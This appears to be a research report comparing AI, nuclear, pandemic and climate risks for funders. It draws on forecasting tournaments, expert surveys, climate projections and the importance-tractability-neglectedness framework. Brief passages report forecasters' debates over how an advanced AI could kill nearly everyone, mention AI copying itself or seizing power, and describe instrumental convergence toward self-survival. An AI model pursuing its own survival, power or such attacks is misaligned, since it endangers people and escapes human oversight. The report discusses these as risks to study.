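| Threat | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists | Existential catastrophe, Ord |
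|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| Climate change | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 0.1% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 9% | 20% | 17% |

Superforecasters thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction, but they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. Dividing their median extinction forecasts by their median catastrophe forecasts suggests that they expected roughly one in six AI catastrophes to wipe out humanity, compared with one in fifty nuclear catastrophes. A foundation could use these forecasts to prioritize nuclear war if it mainly wants to prevent hundreds of millions of deaths, or AI if it mainly wants to prevent extinction.

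The comparison also depends on the date. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 0.5%, 50 times the 0.01% they gave for an AI catastrophe. They expected nuclear risk to build up fairly steadily and most of the AI risk to come after 2030.

The specialists' columns combine extinction estimates from different groups, so they don't show how any one person ranked the risks: 29 AI specialists estimated the risk from AI, 13 nuclear specialists the risk from nuclear weapons, and seven biorisk specialists the risks from pathogens. Williams writes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters and every group of experts thought biological risk was less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The medians don't quite fit that summary, since biorisk specialists gave engineered pathogens 1% and nuclear specialists gave nuclear weapons 0.55%.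 The groups were so small that one or two different participants could have reversed that order.

Ord and the superforecasters both ranked AI as the greatest extinction risk. Ord thought AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought it about five times as likely to cause extinction. They also disagreed about which threat came second, with Ord ranking engineered pandemics far above nuclear war and the superforecasters ranking nuclear war higher. Hadshar writes that they agreed about the ratios between the risks and disagreed only about their size, but these estimates give different ratios.

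### Why climate change has no figure

The tournament's climate questions covered temperatures and clean technology, but not the chance that climate change would cause a catastrophe or extinction. In pilot interviews, climate experts had told the organizers that warming was extremely unlikely to cause extinction, and that its effects would come too slowly to kill a tenth of humanity within five years.

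Climate change's absence from the list therefore does not mean that forecasters put its risk at zero. If warming helped kill a billion people over fifty years, it would count as a catastrophe in the tournament only if at least 800 million of them died within a single five-year period. This definition suits sudden disasters such as nuclear war, so ranking climate change last based on these medians depends partly on the five-year limit. The pilot interviews are a better reason to rank it low on extinction risk, but they did not produce a numerical estimate.

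The Forethought Foundation, a research group, hired Good Judgment to ask its superforecasters 22 questions about the long-term risks of climate change, including one on human extinction. *Superforecasting long term risks and climate change* describes the exercise. Because all the questions were about climate change, the exercise could not show how the same forecasters would have ranked it against AI and pandemics.

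### What the forecasters disagreed about

On AI, the teams argued mainly about whether very advanced systems would arrive this century and whether such systems could kill nearly everyone. Doubters said that reaching millions of people in remote places would take resources that an AI system would have little reason to spend. Others listed possible means, such as engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an attack would need to succeed only once. The teams also disagreed about whether people would hand critical systems over to AI for efficiency or refuse because of the danger.

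In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or transform society as deeply. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The gap between the groups shrank from about ninefold to sixfold, so their disagreement was mostly about what AGI would do and only slightly about when it would come.

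The teams disagreed about which past events to use in estimating nuclear risk. Some started from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while others noted that no bombing has ever killed a tenth of humanity. Some tried to count Cold War near misses and guess how close each had come to war, but some of those incidents may still be secret. The teams disagreed most about nuclear winter. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, while others doubted that a global war would. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that this disagreement explains why the experts' estimate was twice the superforecasters' for a nuclear catastrophe but more than seven times theirs for extinction.

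Teams commonly estimated that a natural pathogen had killed more than 1% of humanity about once every 300 years, which implies a 20–24% chance of another such pandemic by 2100. The superforecasters' median was much lower, at 3.63%, mainly because they expected vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance to keep working. The biorisk specialists gave 8.14%.

The specialists' answers about engineered diseases are harder to reconcile. They thought human extinction from an engineered pathogen was 100 times as likely as superforecasters did, yet their median forecast for bioweapon attacks killing over 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, lower than the superforecasters'. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with the particular routes to disaster, or that the specialists may have been thinking of routes the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing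 a pathogen. If the second explanation is right, some of the pandemic risk in the table could equally be counted as AI risk.

### Where participants would have put the money

The organizers also asked participants how they would divide three resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes.

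Experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share on all three questions, both before and after the tournament, except that superforecasters afterward gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters thought AI was underfunded on the margin but that nuclear risk deserved more money in total.

Forecasters don't always think the next grant should go to the likeliest threat. Superforecasters gave AI well under a 1% chance of causing extinction and thought it about half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, but they still wanted most of the next $10,000, or at least the largest share, to go to AI. They answered in 2022, before AI safety funding grew quickly, so they might now choose differently.

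### Four months of argument changed few minds

Participants had money at stake and four months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither specialists nor superforecasters moved the other side much. They argue that this would be surprising if people had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they had looked for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs, with no early results to prove them wrong. Participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

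The tournament's format may also help explain why the estimates stayed apart. Participants commenting on the institute's announcement described anonymous teams and written exchanges in which feedback often took more than a week. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics and gradually lost motivation. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Face-to-face debate among fewer people might have moved the estimates closer together, so the tournament is weak evidence that better arguments could not do so.

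Forecasts were also strongly correlated across risks, so people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease as well. Part of each forecast seems to reflect a general sense of how fragile civilization is, which makes the overall level of the estimates less trustworthy than the ratios between them. Specialists and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from AI at about five times that from nuclear weapons, although the specialists' figures were seven to eight times as high as the superforecasters'. A ranking depends on these ratios, but the two groups did not always agree on them either. Superforecasters considered AI 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, while specialists considered it three times as likely.

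Recruitment probably affected how high the estimates were too. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members often see AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The organizers recruited partly through the movement's online forum and groups that study existential risk. Williams expects the 14 biorisk experts in the tournament, eight of them graduate students, were more worried about extinction than people at an ordinary health security conference would be. But involvement in the movement doesn't explain every high figure. The nuclear specialists' median for extinction was more than five times the estimate for existential catastrophe by Ord, one of the movement's founders.

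The wording of a question can also change the estimates. In the institute's survey of the public, people gave far lower chances of extinction when they answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, than when they answered in percentages. The institute has not tested whether experts and superforecasters do the same.

### How the forecasts have done so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and AI specialists both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. By mid-2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and AI specialists 8.6%. Across the olympiad question and three standard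 tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and climate specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were closer on AI and further off on climate technology.

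The results give a funder some reason to think AI risk is higher than the superforecasters did in 2022. They had underestimated how fast AI would progress, and their estimates quadrupled when they assumed AGI by 2070. But that raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 to only 1%, a sixth of the specialists' figure under the same assumption. The specialists' better forecasts of mathematics tests also don't show that they know whether powerful AI would kill people. The errors about climate technology suggest that emissions might fall more slowly than forecasters expected, but none of the 38 questions was about how much harm warming would do to people.

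Overall, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both did much better than the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended recent trends. The median of many forecasts was clearly better than a typical single forecast, but it did not beat the trend formula. The institute notes that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple formulas do well on those.

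The institute found no link, for any risk, between accuracy on the 38 questions and views about the long run, so these results don't help funders decide whether to trust the more worried or the less worried forecasters. Reciprocal scoring had seemed to favor lower estimates. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for specialists, far below the medians for their whole groups. But superforecasters scored well mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to one another. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030 and may show whether the people who were accurate over eight years hold different views about the end of the century.

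### What counts as a catastrophe in newer studies

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of risk from AI in a Delphi study that ran from September to November 2025. Experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments did nothing new about AI and once assuming sensible, cost-effective precautions. Each expert rated only risks in their own area, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk. In the second and third rounds, experts saw the spread of answers and could revise their own.

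The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no new precautions are taken. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons or copying themselves, followed by 21% for the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. With precautions, both figures fell to 12%, about the same as for environmental harm from AI, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

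These numbers are much higher than those from the tournament, where the AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%. Most of the gap comes from the definition of a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted events that caused, for example, over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on a civilizational scale. COVID-19 killed about twenty times as many people as their threshold requires, but far too few to meet the tournament's. The Delphi study also reports averages, which a few alarmed experts can pull upward, while the tournament reports medians.

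| Exercise | What had to happen | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, AI specialists | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.35% |
| XPT, AI specialists | The same | 2100 | 12% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% |
| XPT, experts | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | 6% |
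| Ord | Existential catastrophe from any cause | About 2120 | 17% |
| Summit attendees | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

Adding up the Delphi study's figures would also mislead. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, because the same events could cause several of the harms at once and they did not ask the experts for a combined probability. They also did not ask which risks would be cheapest to reduce. Their study can help someone choose between kinds of AI risk, but it can't show whether AI should come before climate change or nuclear war, because the experts did not rate those.

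Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament as evidence of a roughly 3% chance that AI causes extinction this century, but that is only the AI specialists' median. The superforecasters' figure was about eight times lower.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun to ask questions more directly relevant to funding decisions. For *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, it asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 and how much particular policies would change that chance. The second estimate is more useful to a funder deciding on a grant.

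### Who answers affects the answer

The highest estimate in the table comes from 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the existential risk field. In February 2026, they estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

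The 25% estimate covers every cause, not only AI, and includes outcomes in which people survive. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it. The wider definition must explain part of the gap between the summit's 25% and the tournament experts' 6%, but the survey did not separate extinction from disempowerment, so it is unclear how much.

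Selection must explain some of the rest, because people who think these risks are small seldom make a career of them or get invited to such a meeting. Critics also complained that the organizers had drawn too heavily on one cluster of like-minded people and, before the survey, had recommended memos that argued for particular priorities. One organizer replied that many attendees had formed their views earlier and that the survey showed wide disagreement.

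Attendees' views on spending did not simply follow their fears. On average, they wanted slightly less effort on preventing AI systems from seizing power, and more on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Nearly all the support for cutting back came from those who expected AGI after 2032. Respondents may have thought power grabs by people were more neglected, as 80,000 Hours did when it added them to its list in 2025. Critics also pointed out that some respondents might have read the question as dividing a fixed budget, and others as allowing them to ask for more of everything.

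Surveys can also lean toward less worry, depending on who answers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and got answers from 111. Over three quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Average agreement that the risks are overstated, on a five-point scale, was 1.6 among AI safety researchers, 3.3 among academics and 3.6 among people in industry. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, so a survey that recruited more of them would have found more worry.

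Field also found that the people who worried least knew the least about ideas from AI safety research. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field takes this to mean that many skeptics have not encountered the main arguments. People who find the arguments unconvincing may also stop reading about them, and people who already worry may seek them out. Either way, a survey of safety researchers will give higher risk estimates than a survey of machine learning researchers in general, so funders who consult only one group will get an estimate that depends on which one.

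## Could climate change end civilization?

The tournament produced no forecast for climate change, so people who rank it below AI rely mostly on climate science. Scientists know a good deal about how hot the planet will get, less about how many people the heat will kill, and very little about whether societies would collapse.

### How hot the planet is likely to get

The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, about the same as the record set in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. Although emissions have almost stopped rising, the planet will keep warming until net carbon dioxide emissions are close to zero.

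The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual report, published in October 2026, projects warming of 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 if governments stick to current policies, and 2.6°C if they also deliver their latest pledges in full, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The Paris Agreement aims for well below 2°C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gave the same figure for current policies but 2.3–2.5°C for the pledges, so projected warming under the pledges has risen in the past year.

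Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts warming on current policies at 2.7°C, up from 2.6°C in 2021–2024. Better data explain most of that rise, but the group also thinks overall government action has stalled for five years.

When 80,000 Hours moved climate change down its priority list, it expected progress in limiting warming to continue. That now looks less certain. UNEP's estimate of warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C to 2.8°C between 2024 and 2025 but has not changed since, and Climate Action Tracker's estimate has risen slightly.

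Climate modelers have dropped the scenarios in which the planet warms by nearly 5°C this century. The highest scenarios behind the last three rounds of reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, led to 4.6–4.9°C of warming by 2100. The highest scenario in the new set (Van Vuuren, 2026) leads to only 3.3°C, according to *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026). Solar power, wind power and batteries have become so cheap that even governments that repealed their climate policies would not burn as much coal as the old scenarios assumed.

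| What governments do | Estimate from | Warming by 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back current policies | Hausfather, new high scenario | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4°C) |
| Keep the policies of 2025 | Hausfather, new medium scenario | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9°C) |
| Keep current policies | UNEP, 2026 | 2.8°C |
| Keep current policies | Climate Action Tracker | 2.7°C |
| Meet their latest pledges | UNEP, 2026 | 2.6°C |
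| Meet their 2030, 2035 and binding long-term targets | Climate Action Tracker | 2.1°C |
| Do everything they have announced | Climate Action Tracker | 1.9°C |

The old worst case is about 1.7°C hotter than the path the world is on now. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of that gap to real progress, and Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* gives the same figure. The rest is there because the old worst case was never very likely. Comparing the 5°C people once feared with the 2.8°C they expect now therefore exaggerates what climate policy has achieved.

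### The chance of 4°C or more

The same emissions could warm the planet by much more or much less than these central estimates. Scientists are unsure how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide (climate sensitivity) and how much carbon the land and oceans will keep absorbing. Hausfather (2025), in *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming*, compared six analyses with central estimates from 2.4°C to 2.9°C and concluded that warming could still reach 4°C if the climate responded strongly. One of the six, by the research firm Rhodium Group, gives a range of 2.3–3.4°C and a less than 5% chance of staying under 2°C, according to E&E News' *95% chance global temperatures surpass 2 degrees*.

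If governments keep their 2025 policies, the chance of warming passing 4°C by 2100 is slightly under 5%, because the top of the 5–95% range is 3.9°C. If they roll those policies back, the range implies a chance of roughly 10–15%. *New Global Climate Scenarios*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, projects more warming under a rollback, about 3.5°C, and warns that recent temperatures have risen faster than scientists expected.

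The scenarios have no assigned probabilities, so there is no overall estimate of the chance of 4°C. If the rollback has a one-in-five chance and the policies of 2025 continue otherwise, the chance of 4°C is about 6%. Stronger policies would lower it.

Most rankings of global threats also understate the danger of climate change because they cover only this century or the next hundred years. Under 2025 policies, warming passes 3°C around 2110 and has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150.

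### How many people would die

R. Daniel Bressler published one of the best-known estimates of climate deaths in *Nature Communications* in 2021. He added published findings on how heat affects death rates to a standard model of the economy and the climate. The model projects 83 million extra deaths by 2100 with 4.1°C of warming and 9 million with 2.4°C. Its most extreme version projects nearly 300 million.

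Bressler's estimate of 83 million deaths is the most quoted, but it assumes 4.1°C of warming, which is now above the whole 5–95% range for current policies. A straight line between his two main results gives about 26 million deaths at 2.8°C. In his model, deaths rise faster than temperature, so the model itself would probably give a lower number, perhaps between 10 and 25 million.

Bressler counted only deaths from heat. He left out floods, crop failures and civil unrest, and acknowledged that the true number could be smaller or larger than his estimate. Crop failures are probably the most serious omission, because famine could kill far more people than heat does. However, 80,000 Hours notes that cold now kills about nine times as many people as heat, and that warming so far has prevented more deaths from cold than it has caused from heat. That balance should worsen as the planet warms, above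 all in poor, hot countries.

Other estimates vary widely:

| Estimate | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization | 2030–2050 | 250,000 a year |
| Bressler, 2.4°C | To 2100 | 9 million in total |
| Bressler, 4.1°C | To 2100 | 83 million in total |
| Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of countries at high risk, with unabated warming | By 2100 | 3.4 million a year |

Another paper projected a billion deaths by 2100, but 80,000 Hours dismisses its methods as ad hoc. 80,000 Hours compares the more credible estimates with deaths from the main diseases of poor countries, such as tuberculosis, which killed about 1.28 million people in 2022, and malaria, which killed more than 600,000 in 2020. On that basis, it treats climate change as about as pressing as global health. It also cites a forecast that global life expectancy will grow by 4.6 years between 2022 and 2050, even after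 accounting for rising temperatures.

Bressler's central estimate of deaths at 4.1°C of warming is eight times Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold for a global catastrophe. But even 3.4 million deaths a year would total 17 million in five years, about a fiftieth of the number the tournament's definition required.

Climate change comes closer to AI when the two are compared on expected deaths this century. The superforecasters' medians imply at least 44 million expected deaths from AI by 2100. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction accounts for 30 million of these, and a further 1.75% chance of killing at least 800 million accounts for the other 14 million. The total is roughly two to four times the heat deaths that Bressler's model suggests under current policies, not counting famine or floods. A funder who trusted the superforecasters and cared only about deaths this century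 could reasonably give the two similar priority. The AI specialists' medians imply more than 300 million expected deaths, which would put AI well ahead.

### Lost output

80,000 Hours, summarizing the IPCC's work, describes two ways economists estimate the cost of warming. Bottom-up models add up separate kinds of damage, such as flooded land, lower harvests and workers slowed by heat. They project that 2–3.5°C of warming would cut world output in 2100 by 1–10%. Top-down models extrapolate from how past changes in the weather affected economic growth, and some estimate losses of around 20%.

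Top-down results depend heavily on statistical choices. A reanalysis of one prominent model found a 95% confidence interval that ran from an 84% loss of output to a 359% gain. Replacing the model's controls with those of a rival model would have produced an estimate that warming made the world slightly richer. Such a wide range is not evidence that warming is harmless or that it would cause collapse.

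All these losses are relative to a world without climate change, which economists expect to be much richer than today's. In the poorest of the IPCC's standard scenarios, income per person doubles by 2100, so a 20% loss would still leave it 60% higher than it is now. But an average can hide ruin in particular places, and the poorest people will suffer most. The argument also depends on continued growth, which people who fear collapse dispute. The new climate scenarios already use less optimistic socioeconomic assumptions, with income per person in 2100 between 10% and 25% lower in most cases than modelers previously assumed.

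### Why extinction looks very unlikely

80,000 Hours puts the chance that climate change directly causes human extinction at less than 1 in 1,000,000. It argues that the IPCC's assessments already allow for feedbacks, in which warming causes further warming, and for tipping points, beyond which a change such as the loss of an ice sheet becomes hard to stop. Even with these effects, scientists consider it extremely unlikely that runaway warming would make the whole planet uninhabitable. 80,000 Hours also argues that people have adapted to changes in climate before and would have decades or centuries to do so again.

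That estimate leaves out wars and other disasters that warming might set off. Ord's figure for climate change is a thousand times higher, partly because it covers existential catastrophe and not only extinction.

John Halstead, a researcher who has worked on climate for charities in the effective altruism movement, reached a similar conclusion in his book-length report *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022). He built several models of the direct risk of extinction and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000 over all time. He relied partly on evidence from periods in the distant past when the planet was far warmer than anyone projects for 2100 and mammals flourished. This is good evidence that heat alone would not make the Earth uninhabitable, but it is weaker evidence about a civilization of 8 billion people who depend on a few staple crops, and the planet is now warming much faster than it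 did in most of those periods.

Some scientists think the models understate the feedbacks. *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* (Ripple 2025) warns that the further temperatures rise above 1.5°C and the longer they stay there, the greater the risk that feedbacks will strengthen one another and commit the planet to much more heat, even if people later cut emissions sharply. If that is right, the chances of 4°C given above are too low, particularly after 2100. The next generation of climate models should help settle the question, because many of them will calculate how much carbon the land and oceans absorb instead of taking the amount of carbon dioxide in the air as given, as earlier generations did. But even a hothouse planet would cause human extinction only if it killed everyone, including people in the coldest regions.

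### The case that scientists have neglected the worst outcomes

80,000 Hours refers readers who doubt its view to *Climate Endgame* (2022), a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Luke Kemp, Chi Xu and colleagues. They argue that researchers have studied mild warming far more than the bad and worst cases, so nobody knows whether climate change could cause a worldwide collapse or eventually extinction. They give no probability for either outcome, but they consider the risk dangerously unexplored and argue that it is prudent to plan for the worst case as well as the most likely one.

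Some researchers give four reasons to take the worst cases seriously. Changes in climate played a part in the fall of some past societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions. Warming could help start other disasters, such as wars or epidemics. It could also strain many systems at once, so that failed harvests, debt crises and unrest in different countries worsen one another. A hotter planet would also make it harder to recover from another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

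If emissions are high and the population grows fast, about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, according to one calculation. Only about 30 million people live in such places today.

S. J. Beard, Lauren Holt and colleagues had made a related argument in *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2021). They accepted that nobody can currently verify the claim that climate change is an imminent threat to humanity, and offered a framework for investigating it. Their main concern was a "global systems death spiral", in which failing ecosystems damage the societies that depend on them, and those societies then damage the ecosystems further. For example, drought might ruin a country's farms, and hungry people might then clear forests that had kept the region wet. Estimates such as Bressler's cannot capture this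 feedback, because he considered one kind of harm and held the rest of society constant.

If few people have looked for such spirals, the lack of evidence for them is only weak reassurance. But this argument doesn't show how likely they are. It is a stronger reason to fund research on extreme warming than to rank climate change above AI. Such research would cost very little compared with the trillions of dollars of climate finance.

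Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated. They argued that researchers had, if anything, paid too much attention to extremes, because so many studies of climate damage assumed emissions that were no longer plausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that the risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study. Replying to another letter, from Bhowmik and colleagues, they added that studying extreme risks does not conflict with democratic climate action.

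The new scenarios support Burgess and his co-authors on emissions. The high-emissions scenario behind the figure of 2 billion people led to 3.7°C of warming by 2100, which is higher than the central estimate for any of the new scenarios, so the figure is probably too high. Kemp and colleagues have a stronger case on how the climate responds to emissions. The World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates the modeling, says in its *cmip7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 in the new high scenario. There is little research on what 4°C would do to governments, trade and food supplies all at once.

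### Does uncertainty favor climate change over AI?

People who want to rank climate change higher sometimes argue that the deep uncertainty about it is itself a reason for concern. Warming could turn out milder or worse than scientists expect, but a bad surprise would do much more harm than a good one would prevent, so uncertainty raises the expected harm.

80,000 Hours accepts this but says the same is true of AI and pandemics. It adds that the uncertainty may even be smaller for climate change, because the climate is easier to model than an AI catastrophe and scientists have studied it far more. That seems right about temperature, where decades of measurements limit how wrong projections can be. It is less convincing about how societies would respond, which nobody can model well for climate change or AI.

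Uncertainty raises a very small estimate proportionally more than a large one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind each estimate is badly mistaken, and that in that case the true chance of extinction is 1%. That possibility adds about 1 in 10,000 to each risk. The chance of extinction from climate change rises about a hundredfold, from 1 in 1,000,000 to roughly 1 in 10,000, while the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI hardly changes. The adjustment reduces the ratio of AI extinction risk to climate extinction risk from 3,800 to about 38.

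Both 1% figures are invented, but they show why the estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 deserves little weight. Accepting it requires near certainty that the analysis omits no important mechanism, and Kemp and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that. The ranking of AI risk above climate risk is more reliable. For climate change to match the superforecasters' estimate for AI, there would have to be roughly a 38% chance that the reasoning about climate is badly mistaken, and the reasoning about AI would have to contain no similar mistakes.

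## How does the importance, tractability and neglectedness method produce a ranking?

A funder who is sure that AI is more likely than climate change to end civilization still has to work out where the next dollar would do more good. The usual tool is the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on it, Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of Coefficient Giving. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned it into a formula, which 80,000 Hours adopted.

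### The formula

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good that an extra dollar does into three ratios and multiplies them:

- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- Neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Importance is the good done per share of the problem solved, tractability is the share solved per proportional increase in resources, and neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources per extra dollar. Multiplying the three cancels the share solved and the increase in resources, which leaves good done per extra dollar. A 2025 post, *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, treats this as the chain rule from calculus. If G is the good done, P the share solved and R the resources already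 at work, then dG/dR = (dG/dP) × (dP/d ln R) × (1/R).

Importance is the value of solving, say, 1% of the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that 1% more money or staff would solve. Neglectedness depends only on what others already spend, since a dollar adds a millionth to a $1 million budget and a billionth to a $1 billion one.

In the invented world with a flood and a crop blight, another $100 million would avert 10,000 expected deaths from the flood or 200,000 from the blight. Governments there already spend $40 billion on the flood and $200 million on the blight. The extra money raises flood spending by 0.25% and cuts the chance of a flood from 30% to 29.9%, which solves about 0.33% of the problem. It raises blight spending by 50% and cuts the chance of a blight from 5% to 4.9%, which solves 2% of the problem.

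| Invented threat | Importance: deaths averted per 1% solved | Tractability: share solved per 1% more money | Neglectedness: increase from $100 million | Product: deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 30,000 | 1.33% | 0.25% | 10,000 |
| Blight | 100,000 | 0.04% | 50% | 200,000 |

On this definition, flood work is 33 times as tractable as blight work, even though the same grant does far less for it, because 1% more flood spending is $400 million and 1% more blight spending is $2 million. Tractability in the formula therefore differs from the everyday idea of how much a given grant achieves. Someone who scores the blight as tractable because small sums go far, and then gives it more points for being neglected, has counted its small budget twice. *The important neglected tractable framework needs to be* describes people counting it a third time, by also scoring a problem as more important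 because neglect has left it serious.

### Points instead of ratios

The ratios vary so widely that 80,000 Hours converts them into points. Two extra points represent a tenfold increase. The scale is logarithmic, so users add the points instead of multiplying the ratios. Cancer causes about 8% of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7%, so cancer is about three times as large a problem and scores about one point more for scale.

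| Points | Scale: cut in extinction risk if solved | Neglectedness: yearly spending | Solvability: share that doubling the effort would solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | |
| 14 | 1% | | |
| 12 | 0.1% | $100,000 or less | |
| 10 | 0.01% | $1 million | |
| 8 | 0.001% | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | $10 billion | 0.1% |
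| 0 | 0.0000001% | $100 billion | 0.01% |

80,000 Hours also expresses scale in terms of world output, poor people's incomes and years of healthy life, though it calls the exchange rates between these measures extremely uncertain. It assumes that every problem gets at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise. Someone choosing a career can add up to four points for personal fit, enough to make up for a hundredfold difference between problems.

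80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another when their scores differ by four points or more, and it treats a difference of three or less as a close call. The scores sometimes imply that one problem is 10,000 times as good to work on as another, but 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the real gaps are that large, partly because a very high score may result from an unnoticed mistake.

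### AI against climate change, step by step

Ord estimates a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI and a 1 in 1,000 chance of one from climate change. If the two catastrophes would be equally bad, solving 1% of the AI problem removes 0.1 percentage points of risk and solving 1% of the climate problem removes 0.001, so AI scores 100 times as high on importance.

For neglectedness, Coefficient Giving estimates that climate philanthropy is about 20 times as large as AI safety funding, so an extra dollar increases AI safety funding by a percentage 20 times larger. If 1% more money would solve the same share of each problem, the tractability ratio is 1. Multiplying the ratios for scale, tractability and neglectedness gives 100 × 1 × 20 = 2,000, so on these inputs the next dollar does 2,000 times as much good against AI risk as against climate change. In points, AI leads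 by 4 for scale and 2.6 for neglectedness, or 6.6 in all.

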